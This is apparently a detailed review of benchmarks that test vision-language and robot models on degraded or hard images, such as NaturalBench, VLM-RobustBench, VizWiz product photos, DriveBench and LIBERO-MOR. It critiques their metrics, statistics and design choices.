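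The team then chose a threshold for every group so that the model gave each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy jumped from 40.5% to 75.6%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 14.4% to 49.7%. (The starting scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because the team used probabilities instead of generated text.)

The team acknowledges that this makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to answer each question on its own. Random guessing would also get 16.7% of the groups right instead of 6.25%, since there are only six ways to give each answer twice. That increase is far too small to explain GPT-4o's gain. When the team adjusted the threshold for each question instead, GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, where chance is 50%, so it nearly always gave "yes" relatively more weight for the right photograph.

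This lean seems to vary from one group to the next, so subtracting a general preference for "yes" does little to correct it. The best single threshold for all groups raised GPT-4o's group accuracy by only 0.2 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 2.1. Correcting each group separately requires information that a model wouldn't have when someone asks about a single photograph. A method that adjusts each answer for its probability without the image helped some models but reduced GPT-4o's group accuracy by 2.9 points.

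### Scores since 2024

A later revision of *NaturalBench* adds two closed models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 47.3% of the groups right and OpenAI's o3 got 55.1%, still 37 points behind people. o3 closed about 30% of the gap between GPT-4o and people. The error rate on single answers was 18.4% for GPT-4o, 13.9% for o3 and 2.5% for people.

Unlike the 2024 models, o3 got about as many groups right as independent errors would predict (55.0%), so repeating the same answer for both photographs may be less of a problem for it. But if its errors tend to cluster in difficult groups, that would raise the score and could hide some of the bias.

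*Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for smaller open models. The table gives group accuracy in per cent, with the *NaturalBench* score for models that appear in both papers.

| Model | Gu and colleagues | *NaturalBench* |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 36.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.6 | |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 25.8 | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.3 | |
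| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.2 | |
| InternVL2-8B | 23.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 12.0 | 14.8 |

The InternVL2 scores nearly match, but Qwen2-VL scores almost 9 points lower in the newer test, so the procedures can't have been equivalent for every model. Gu and colleagues also give the chance level for groups as 12.5%, although four coin flips would give 6.25%. The scores are therefore weak evidence that Qwen3-VL is worse at this than Qwen2.5-VL, or that InternVL3.5 is only half as good as InternVL3. Still, the best of these small models seems to have caught up with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL from 2024, at 36.2% against 36.9%, which is progress for a model its size.

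The 37-point gap for o3 probably overstates how far the best models of late 2026 are behind people, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Future scores will be harder to interpret if the photographs and answers have entered training data. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on half of NaturalBench, with the images, raised its group accuracy on the other half by 10 points. Pairing stops a model from scoring higher by memorising questions without their images, but not from learning the photographs too. Running the same search on a new collection of captioned photographs would avoid this problem at a fairly modest cost.

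## Degraded copies of standard test sets

Testers can take a set that already has reliable answers, damage its pictures with software and ask the same questions again, which takes less work than finding new photographs. Each damaged picture is compared with its original, so apart from chance, any loss of accuracy must come from the damage. The method also avoids the selection effect, because it doesn't use a model to choose the items. But it assumes that the original answer is still correct for the damaged picture, which isn't always true.

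### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used this design for image classifiers. Their set, ImageNet-C, contains ordinary damage such as noise and blur. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), describes 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, and asks researchers not to train on any of the 75 combinations. To score a network on corruption $c$, add up its error rates $E$ over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

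$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

A second version of the measure subtracts each network's error on clean images, leaving only the error that the damage adds. By that measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found a negligible difference between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

Researchers now also degrade the test sets of generative VLMs. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used this approach to check a new training method in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*. *RoboStressBench* (2026) covers physical disturbances in robot scenes.

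### VLM-RobustBench

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest recent test of this kind. It uses 49 alterations, 42 of them at low, medium and high severity and seven, such as flipping the picture, that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. It tests 11 open models on 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly needs the image, and a reported 532 from the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge and reasoning. The main results come from the nine models that had to answer with a single letter.

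Most alterations lowered accuracy very little, but a few lowered it far more. Averaged over all 133 settings, the nine models lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points on MMBench. The table shows average accuracy drops on MMBench for the three Qwen3-VL models and the three InternVL3.5 models.

| Alteration | Qwen, low | Qwen, high | InternVL, low | InternVL, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 30.56 |
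| Elastic warping | 0.78 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 26.30 |
| Zoom blur | 0.55 | 10.94 | 1.60 | 13.36 |
| Shot noise | 0.55 | 5.12 | 3.28 | 12.39 |
| Pixelation | 0.16 | 6.06 | 0.55 | 12.97 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 7.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The largest drop was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under strong upsampling. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 severe corruptions caused, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1.

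Larger models were not reliably more robust. The Qwen models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters lost 1.9, 2.5 and 1.7 points on average, though the largest is hard to compare by size because it uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. InternVL3.5 lost 3.5 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.7 at 14 billion, but even its largest model lost more than the smallest Qwen.

Reasoning before answering didn't prevent accuracy loss either. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons at length dropped by as much as 23.1 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 9.0 for the version that answers directly. It also had more accuracy to lose, since it scored 50.0% on intact images and the direct version scored 35.2%.

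### How mild is mild?

Saxena and colleagues emphasise that low-severity glass blur costs 8.1 points on MMBench while high-severity darkening costs only 1.6. They conclude that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty for a model. (Elsewhere they list a loss of 3.99 points for the Qwen models under the same darkening. That doesn't fit their count of answers that went from right to wrong, which averages 3.1% for those models. Glass blur costs them 6.96 points, so it does more harm on either figure.)

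The comparison depends on what "low" and "high" mean, though. The team set a separate scale for each alteration and didn't test how much each setting hinders people. Darkening an image to a tenth of its original brightness scales every pixel by the same factor and leaves most outlines in place, even though the change looks drastic on a screen.

The glass blur scale may even be reversed. Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels and smooths the result, and the only published setting is the amount of smoothing, which rises with severity. If the amount of shuffling stays the same, extra smoothing could hide some of it, which would make the "low" setting the harshest. That would explain why the drops for both families in the table shrink as severity rises.

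The upsampling result is also puzzling. Enlarging a picture sixfold removes no information, yet it lowers the Qwen models' scores by 29 points, while shrinking it to 15% of its size lowers them by 5. Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation disturbs the image encoder's patches. But the published settings give only a scale factor. If the software also cropped the enlarged picture back to its original size, the three severities would leave 44%, 11% and 3% of the scene, and large losses would be unsurprising. The altered images need checking before anyone acts on this result.

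Saxena and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall steadily as severity increased in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these cases could be noise, because if an alteration has no effect at any severity, the accuracy drops measured at three severities will be out of order by chance five times out of six.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

A model can keep its score on damaged images simply because it never needed them. Saxena and colleagues therefore also measure each model's blind baseline. Visual gain is the clean accuracy minus that baseline,

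$$\text{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{blind}},$$

and relative corruption error is the share of the gain that the damage removes:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{damaged}}}{\text{VG}}\times 100\%.$$

A value of 100% means the model does no better with the damaged image than with no image. The table gives this percentage for Qwen3-VL-4B under its worst setting on each test set.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
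|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Blind baseline | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Worst accuracy drop | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Relative corruption error | 55% | 104% |

On MMBench, the worst corruption removes 55% of the performance the model gains from images. On MMMU-Pro, the drop is much smaller but equals 104% of that gain, so the model does worse than with no image. Saxena and colleagues call such corruptions "truly adversarial".

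That description depends on a difference of one correct answer. No whole number of correct answers out of 532 gives 31.5%, but the clean accuracies of all nine models fit a total of 324 questions. If that was the real total, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 102 questions correctly with intact images, 79 with no images and 78 with the worst damage. The 104% is then the 24 correct answers lost to damage divided by the 23 lost when the images were removed. With another sample of questions, the score without images could easily shift by eight, which would make the ratio 160% if the score rose or 77% if it fell.

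Qwen3-VL-4B's average over all 133 settings on MMMU-Pro is −6.8%, an apparent improvement on damaged images. Multiplied by the visual gain, that is half a point, or between one and two questions. The model beat its clean score in 74% of the settings, but these results aren't independent evidence, because every setting is compared with the same clean score. Two more right answers on the intact images would have turned the average improvement into a loss.

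On MMBench, the visual gains are large and similar, from 43.6 to 50.8 points, so the ratio is stable but adds little. Ranking the nine models by mean relative corruption error instead of mean accuracy drop only swaps two adjacent models. The correction would matter more on MMMU-Pro, where the gains range from 7.1 to 17.0 points, but it is unreliable there.

*ChEF* (2023) divided the drop in accuracy by the model's accuracy above random guessing, which is a steadier denominator. With ten options, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 21.5 points above chance on MMMU-Pro, so a drop of 7.4 points is a 34% loss. But this denominator also includes any accuracy the model gets from the text alone.

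Saxena and colleagues also computed the ImageNet-C score, using Gemma 3 12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline for MMBench. Qwen3-VL-30B came first, with 62.9% as many errors as Gemma. Its error rate on clean images is already 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so here the score mostly repeats the clean result.

### The largest of 133 drops

A worst-case drop is biased upwards because choosing the largest drop selects for bad luck as well as harmful damage. At medium severity, about 5.5% of MMMU-Pro answers change between right and wrong. If these changes were pure chance, a single drop measured on 324 questions would have a standard error of 1.3 points, and the largest of 133 independent drops would be about 3.4 points, even for a model that the damage didn't affect. The two Molmo2 models have worst drops of 5.6 points, so much of that could be luck.

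On MMBench, the same calculation gives about 2 points, which is trivial compared with drops of 26 to 34. Upsampling was also the worst setting there for all nine models. A simple remedy is to find the worst setting on half of the questions and measure the drop on the other half.

### When the right answer changes

Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers for every alteration. That is reasonable for compression, but mirroring an image swaps left and right, and turning it upside down swaps above and below. If 5% of a set's questions ask which side something is on, a model with perfect vision would lose 5 points on the mirrored images because its correct answers to those questions would be marked wrong. Colour inversion causes the same problem for questions about colour.

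The average drops of 6.9 points for mirroring, 10.3 for turning the picture upside down and 10.1 for inversion therefore combine real mistakes with reference answers that no longer fit the altered picture. Relabelling or removing the affected questions would separate the two. Inverted photographs are rare in use, so a real weakness there would seldom matter, but phones and scanners can easily produce upside-down pictures.

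Other alterations make a question unanswerable, for instance by covering the object needed to answer it with a block. People would fail on these items too, so without human scores, nobody can tell how many of the failures in *VLM-RobustBench* are on natural adversarial items.

### From the camera to the model

*R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested people as well as 20 models. It divided the path from scene to model into seven steps, with 33 kinds of damage across them. For the first two steps, the scene and the camera, the team took a good photograph and then another under worse conditions, such as poor light or a shaking lens. They used software to add damage from the remaining steps, such as sensor noise, compression and lost data. The set has 1,485 questions, each with a clean and a damaged image.

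Li and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 and report two measures. Absolute robustness $R_a$ is the score on the damaged image. Relative robustness also asks whether the model was right to begin with:

$$R_r=S(\text{truth},\text{clean answer})\times S(\text{clean answer},\text{damaged answer}),$$

where $S$ scores how well two answers agree. In their example, the sky is clear, the model answers "sunny" for the clean image and "rainy" for the damaged one, and the scores are 0.8 and 0.4. The product is 0.32. The second factor alone would reward a model for repeating the same mistake.

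The next table compares the absolute robustness of GPT-4o, the best model in the test, with that of people.

| Damage | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Low strength | 0.644 | 0.671 |
| Medium strength | 0.615 | 0.670 |
| High strength | 0.604 | 0.672 |
| Scene | 0.578 | 0.625 |
| Camera | 0.572 | 0.602 |
| Sensor electronics | 0.614 | 0.675 |
| Compression | 0.656 | 0.663 |
| Transmission | 0.657 | 0.713 |
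| Decoding | 0.620 | 0.708 |
| Enhancement | 0.634 | 0.692 |

The first three rows are good evidence of a natural adversarial effect. As the damage gets stronger, GPT-4o's score falls by 4 points while people's scores don't change. This is odd, because Li and colleagues define high strength as damage severe enough to mislead people. Perhaps the questions seldom concerned the damaged part. The human scores also come from only five people, with the best and worst left out, and the five had seen examples of the damage beforehand.

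Li and colleagues conclude that damage in the scene or camera harms models far more than damage at later steps. GPT-4o scores lowest on scene and camera damage, but so do people. The gap between GPT-4o and people is 3 points for camera damage and almost 9 for decoding errors. The team could rephotograph only scenes it had access to, so the scene and camera tests probably use different pictures from the rest, and those pictures may be harder.

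Photographed damage seems to test something slightly different from the other six steps. Its ranking of models correlates with their rankings at 0.62 to 0.71, while their rankings correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.93. This fits the weak link that Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural robustness in classifiers.

*R-Bench* is still in use, and *Robust-U1* (2026) reports results at the benchmark's three degradation strengths. *CLEAR* (2026) criticises *R-Bench* for having no clean counterparts or control of severity, which contradicts Li and colleagues' description. The criticism may refer to a separate set of damaged images that *CLEAR* used.

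### Where the tests agree

Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 3,000 images from VQA-v2, applying 14 corruptions at five severities. Shot noise and zoom blur did the most harm, and brightness changes did the least. Their paper, *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, was presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2025.

One of the six models, PNP, distorts the averages. It chains several networks together, and it scored 64.8% on clean images but between 41.8% and 46.0% under every corruption, however mild. The drop is so even that a fault in the set-up seems more likely than real damage from the corruptions. Across the other five models, shot noise lowers scores by an average of 16.3 points, zoom blur by 15.0, JPEG compression by 2.7 and brightness by 1.6. Saxena and colleagues also found that zoom blur lowered scores a lot and that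 compression and darkening had little effect. The Qwen and Molmo2 models they tested handled shot noise better than Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5, so newer models can differ widely in how well they cope with it.

Ishmam and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably more robust. ViLT, the smallest model, lost 5.6 points on average, compared with 7.3 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has about 150 times as many parameters. But LLaVA was still more accurate on the damaged images, at 72.5% against 65.7%. The team combined five measures into one robustness score. LLaVA ranked first when average error counted for 60% of the score, and ViLT ranked first with the other weights they tried.

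The results in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to be almost the reverse of those in *VLM-RobustBench*. According to the supplement, 11 models averaged 65.0% on clean images, 55.1% with blur, 56.2% with compression and 63.9% with geometric changes. Compression did the second most harm and geometric changes did the least.

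Much of the conflict comes from definitions. Qiu and colleagues call a change geometric only if it moves every pixel by the same rule, as rotation does. They put local warping in a separate group, where accuracy was 59.3%. In *VLM-RobustBench*, too, elastic warping caused the large geometric losses, and rotation was never among the five worst alterations on MMBench. Any ranking of damage types also depends partly on how severe the researchers made each one. This may explain the difference over compression, since Qiu and colleagues raised the severity of some corruptions until people could only just recognise the image.

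The newest results, from August 2026, come from *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models, including some of the stronger closed ones, on 273 questions that come with text, sound, and video or a still image. People checked the damaged images and sound, and the team kept the 80.5% that were still interpretable. The team also averaged results over up to three random versions of each alteration, which reduces the influence of chance. Heavy visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 10.6 points, while defocus blur lowered it by 0.5 and low resolution did not lower it. The other 13 models also lost accuracy to noise, and most lost much less to defocus and low resolution.

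Together with the results for glass blur, zoom blur and warping, this suggests that models perform well when an image loses fine detail or brightness, but badly when the detail is scrambled or displaced.

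## Tests built around a use: driving, robots, aerial images and help for blind people

A general corruption suite gives inverted colours the same weight as blur, though blind people's photographs are often blurred and practically never inverted. Tests built around a use take their conditions from that use. They also have to account for some errors doing more harm than others. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) combines a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people with a test of four models. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, recalls an app that confused tinned pears with tinned peaches. A vaguer answer, such as "tinned fruit", would only have meant taking another photograph.

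### Photographs taken by blind people

The photographs in that test come from VizWiz, a service through which blind people send pictures, often with a question, to a paid worker or volunteer. Gurari and colleagues made research datasets from these pictures and questions, and found that many questions went unanswered because the picture didn't show the relevant object. Five crowdworkers captioned each photograph or reported that they couldn't recognise anything in it, and five marked faults such as blur, bad framing and rotation.

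Garg and colleagues started from 23,431 of these photographs and kept the 14,398 that contained text and that at least three workers could caption. At least four workers agreed on a fault in 5,432 of them (38%), while 2,599 (18%) counted as free of faults and the rest fell in between. Field data mainly adds proportions like these, since blurring pictures with software can't show how often people's own photographs are blurred.

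The team then picked out photographs of single packaged products and recorded each product's type, brand and variety. The final set has 729 clean photographs and 1,130 faulty ones. Four models captioned them all. Four researchers graded the 7,436 captions by hand because a language model might accept a caption that confused Coke Zero with Diet Coke. They accepted small spelling mistakes but marked a caption wrong if it missed the brand or variety, or added a serious error. The table gives the percentage of correct captions.

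| Fault | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2, 90B | Molmo, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Blur | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Framing | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1 | 67.8 | 36.4 | 35.5 |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3 | 66.7 | 36.0 | 18.7 |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
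| All three | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| All faulty photographs | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

Rotation lowers GPT-4.1's score by about 9 points and Molmo's by 52. There are only 55 rotated photographs, but a difference that large can't be chance. Of the faulty photographs, 59% had more than one fault. A test suite that applies one kind of damage at a time would not reproduce these combinations.

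Garg and colleagues also report that blur reduces the odds of a correct caption by 88.3%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the drop in accuracy is smaller. In their statistical model, GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from about 97% to 82% when blur is the only fault.

Even that fall may not be all due to blur, because the clean and faulty photographs show different things. A large panel of text, such as a list of ingredients, appears in 12% of the faulty photographs and 5% of the clean ones. This difference probably matters little to GPT-4.1, which did about equally well on faulty photographs with and without a text panel, but there may be other differences that nobody recorded. Field data rarely includes a clean version of the same picture, and nobody controls which faults occur together. In the survey, 63% of users said they usually need two or three photographs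 to get the information they want, so a collection that kept all the attempts would contain near-matched pairs for comparison.

The faulty photographs in the set are also the easier ones. The team had 1,696 after its first review and dropped a third of them during annotation, when it removed any picture whose product it couldn't confidently identify, even after searching online. The remaining items are fair because people can identify the products, though perhaps not at a glance. But users don't know which photographs are too poor to identify a product from, so they send those too. The scores therefore don't show how often a model invents a product when it should ask for another photograph. In the survey, 45% said they mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label, and more than half said they rarely or never check product descriptions with a sighted person.

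The grading doesn't separate minor errors from serious ones either. Suppose tool A leaves out a needed detail in 10% of captions and names the wrong product in 1%, while tool B makes these errors in 5% and 3% of captions. B is more accurate, at 92% against 89%. But if naming the wrong product does a user 20 times as much harm as an omission, A's errors do 0.30 units of harm per caption and B's do 0.65, so B is the worse choice for this user.

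### Aerial images under simulated cloud

An analyst who needs a satellite image from a particular day may have to use a cloudy one. *RemoteShield* (Min, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by adding artificial cloud and fog to images from existing test sets. It uses 3,000 images to test whether models can name the type of scene, along with about 7,000 questions and 2,000 requests to draw a box around an object. A language model also reworded every request in the style of a chatty, hurried or terse user, and people checked the results.

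They compared seven existing models, though not all on every task, with one they had trained, also called RemoteShield. A box counts as correct if its intersection-over-union with the true box is at least 0.5. The accuracies below are percentages, first for the original items and then for the disturbed ones.

| Model | Scenes | Questions | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.23 → 63.33 | 71.38 → 58.34 | 53.95 → 49.35 |
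| GeoChat | 65.43 → 39.28 | 80.98 → 48.97 | 25.15 → 7.35 |
| RemoteReasoner | 65.37 → 54.63 | 68.68 → 53.37 | 36.85 → 27.75 |
| RemoteShield | 75.13 → 70.73 | 89.47 → 86.65 | 68.50 → 64.40 |

GeoChat was built for aerial images and beats the general-purpose Qwen model on the original questions, but it loses 32 points when the items change, while Qwen loses 13. GeoChat is also the older model, so specialisation may not be the reason for its larger loss. RemoteShield's small losses are less surprising because its training included the same kinds of cloud and rewording as the test.

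The comparison's main weakness is that the image and the wording change together, so the drops can't be attributed to cloud alone. A further test on boxes helps a little. Qwen's accuracy fell from 53.85% under the lightest simulated cloud to 35.70% under the heaviest. The first figure is almost level with the clean score, so heavy cloud evidently reduces accuracy substantially. Without human scores, though, it isn't clear how many of the objects a person could still find.

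Min and colleagues mostly compare models by relative drop, the share of clean accuracy a model loses. Here too, a model can have a small drop but low accuracy. A version they trained on a plain mixture of clean and disturbed examples had a slightly smaller relative drop on boxes than RemoteShield (5.58% against 5.99%), but it got only 48.20% of the disturbed items right, while RemoteShield got 64.40%.

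### Driving questions without a camera image

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveBench, a set of questions about what other road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should respond. It has 20,498 questions on 19,200 images, in 17 settings: the original image, 15 kinds of damage and no image. The damage includes snow, darkness, water on the lens and a failed camera. DriveBench reuses the same 1,261 questions for each kind of damage, so the total number of questions is a poor measure of their variety.

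The questions come from an existing set in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers and removed questions that can't be answered from a single image. They then tested 12 models and a group of people.

Damage to the camera images hardly affected most of the models, but they were not relying on the images. When the team replaced the camera image with a black one, accuracy on three-option questions about what an object is doing was as follows.

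| Model | Camera image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72B | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

People got 93.3% right with the camera image. GPT-4o's visual gain was −0.5 points, so it had no benefit from the image to lose in snow or darkness. Xie and colleagues found that a model can make a good guess from the question alone, because it names the camera and gives the object's position in the picture. People did rely on the image, and their scores on questions about the car's own behaviour fell by about 15 points when the images were damaged. Models' scores on those questions had little room to fall, because they were only between 23.0% and 36.5% with clean images, where chance is 25%.

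The last two models in the table do worse with a black image than random guessing would (33%). Perhaps they often declined to answer, which a driver would want but the test counts as an error. A second experiment is consistent with this explanation. When the team mentioned the image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 8 points on average and LLaVA-NeXT's by almost 20, and the models now sometimes replied that the image didn't allow an answer.

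Open questions make this problem even harder to detect. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100, and GPT-4o's advice on planning scored 75.75 with the camera image and 73.21 without it. Advice such as "maintain a safe distance" suits almost any road. So models do give plausible answers with no visual evidence, and a grader that rewards plausibility won't penalise them. The black-image check is still worth copying, but the scores are a poor guide to current models because the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. They are also a poor guide to GPT-4o's rank, because the team favoured questions that GPT-4o could interpret.

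### Hard scenes for robots

*RoboStressBench* has 7,183 items about scenes where a robot might work. It covers physical reasons why things are hard to see, rather than pixel damage, in four groups: material (a transparent cup), viewpoint (an object half out of the frame), lighting (glare or shadow) and geometry (a pile of objects). The team selected 2,927 items from existing datasets, made 2,596 by editing ordinary pictures with image generators, and collected the other 1,660 from the web and their own cameras. About 61% of the items ask the model to locate an object or a free spot. The rest are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations, the state of objects and what to do next.

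The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 at 44.8%. The ranking depends partly on an unusually strict rule for items that ask for a box: the overall score counts only boxes with an intersection-over-union of at least 0.95. Under this rule, Qwen gets 32.1% of boxes right and GPT-5.5 gets 15.0%. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they get 82.0% and 80.3%, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead when the models only have to point at the object. Whether a robot needs such an exact box depends on how it grips things, and many grippers would presumably manage with a less exact one.

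Each edited picture has an original with the same question, so the two can be compared directly. Qwen3-VL models fell from 51.0% on the originals to 35.5% on the edited ones, and Qwen3.6 models fell from 64.3% to 40.1%. InternVL3.5 lost only 0.1 points, but it had started at 10.0%. Some of the Qwen models' loss could come from flaws in the editing, although people checked every edited picture.

The most harmful condition depends on the task. Clutter and hidden objects mainly make it harder to locate things, while several models' performance on planning questions drops more when the material or viewpoint is difficult. However, the benchmark evaluates only the models' answers, and no robot acts on them.

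### From the camera to the robot's movements

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and produces movements. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of these models on 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The score is task success, the share of runs in which the simulator finds the goal achieved at the end, regardless of how the robot achieved it.

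The tests used 22 disturbances at three strengths. Ten affect the camera image, and the others affect the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its commands or the objects around it. Each of the seven models made 13,200 runs with disturbances and 200 without, using five starting conditions per task, for a total of 93,800 runs. The models' average success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without disturbances and from 40% to 63% with them. These are the success rates for five of the models, in per cent.

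| Model | Undisturbed | Mild JPEG compression | Strong motion blur | All disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 0.5 | 62.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 61.5 | 53.0 | 57.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 70.0 | 2.0 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 50.5 | 1.0 | 39.7 |

The compression results give reason to doubt the first column. JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see, yet success is 22 to 34 points lower with it than without it. Each of the 22 disturbances, including a change of brightness, lowers π0.5's success by at least 21 points even at its mildest. The model also does better with five extra objects on the table (93.0%) than with one (75.5%). Perhaps the undisturbed and disturbed runs differed in some other way. If so, that difference could account for half or more of the average loss.

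Comparisons between strengths of the same disturbance are safer because they don't depend on the undisturbed runs. As motion blur increases, π0.5's success rate falls from 65.0% to 34.5% and then 0.5%, while TBD-VLA's stays between 64% and 67%. An image-only test would have missed two other failures. Without information about the robot's position, TBD-VLA succeeds in only 0.5% of runs, while π0.5 still succeeds in 70.5%. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction stops OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA almost completely, though the other five models can handle it.

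### Does lower answer accuracy mean lower task success?

None of these studies measured both on the same systems, so they can't settle this. But there are good reasons not to expect a fixed conversion between the two.

Suppose a task takes 20 decisions, each correct with probability $a$, and a single mistake ruins it. Task success is then $a^{20}$, which is 82% when $a$ is 99% and 36% when $a$ is 95%. If the robot gets a second chance at each decision, success becomes

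$$\left(1-(1-a)^2\right)^{20},$$

which is 99.8% and 95.1%. The same 4-point drop in accuracy lowers success by 46 points in the first case and by 5 in the second.

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that the chance to recover matters. A robot can make up for a missing command with the next one. When the simulator dropped about one command in five, π0.5 still succeeded in 72.5% of runs, about as often as under the mildest disturbances. A delay makes every correction late, and a delay of five steps cut π0.5's success to 35.0%.

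Robots and question-answering models may also be sensitive to different kinds of image damage. Strong defocus blur reduced π0.5's score from 72.5% at the mildest setting to zero, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68.0% to 1.5%. In tests by Kang and colleagues, defocus blur lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's answer accuracy by half a point. This comparison is only a hint because the models and blur strengths differed, but a robot may well need sharper outlines to grasp a bowl than a model needs to answer a question about one.

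DriveBench gives the clearest warning against inferring driving ability from answer accuracy, because GPT-4o answered as accurately with a black image as with a camera image. A small drop in answer accuracy can predict a small drop in task success only if the answers depended on the image. A study could test the link between answers and task success directly by saving frames from a robot's disturbed runs, asking the same model questions about them, and checking whether the runs with more wrong answers are the ones that fail.

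## One set of models tested on classification, segmentation and question answering

An image encoder often serves more than one downstream task, so it's useful to know whether a weakness in one task carries over to the others. In their April 2026 audit, Jia and colleagues tested the same 22 models on classification, segmentation and visual question answering, using misleading text, ImageNet-A and language-induced images for each task.

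### Fitting the models to the tasks

The set includes three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders and a CLIP with a ResNet image encoder from timm, an open library of image models. Six more are versions of robust CLIP, which is CLIP with an image encoder that researchers fine-tuned to resist computed pixel noise. Four are SigLIP 2 encoders, which learn from image-text pairs as CLIP does, but with a loss that judges each pair separately. The other eight are generative VLMs, four from the PaLiGemma2 family and four from BLIP-2. (That makes six families. Jia and colleagues count seven, perhaps because the robust CLIPs come from two training methods, FARE and TeCoA.)

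An encoder only turns images into vectors, so the team had to attach other parts before it could mark regions or answer questions.

| Models | Classification | Segmentation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and robust CLIP (10) | Similarity to "a photo of a" plus the label | CLIPSeg decoder | CLIP-ViL, with an LSTM for the question |
| SigLIP 2 (4) | The same, with a learned scale and bias | Small segmentation head | PaLiGemma2 stands in |
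| PaLiGemma2 (4) | – | – | Its own SigLIP encoder and Gemma 2 language model |
| BLIP-2 (4) | – | Small decoder | Its own language model, OPT or FLAN-T5 |

CLIPSeg turns features from several layers of the image encoder into a map of the pixels that match a phrase. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. SigLIP 2's extra scale and bias are the same for every class, so they don't change which class scores highest.

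The test data also differ by task. PhraseCut, the clean set for segmentation, pairs pictures with phrases and outlines of what each phrase describes.

| Images | Classification | Segmentation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ImageNet-1K | PhraseCut | VQA-v2 |
| Misleading text | RTA-100, ImageNet-typo | PhraseCut with added words | VQA-v2 with added words |
| ImageNet-A | Original labels | Outlines from Grounded-Segment-Anything | Questions and answers from GPT-4o |
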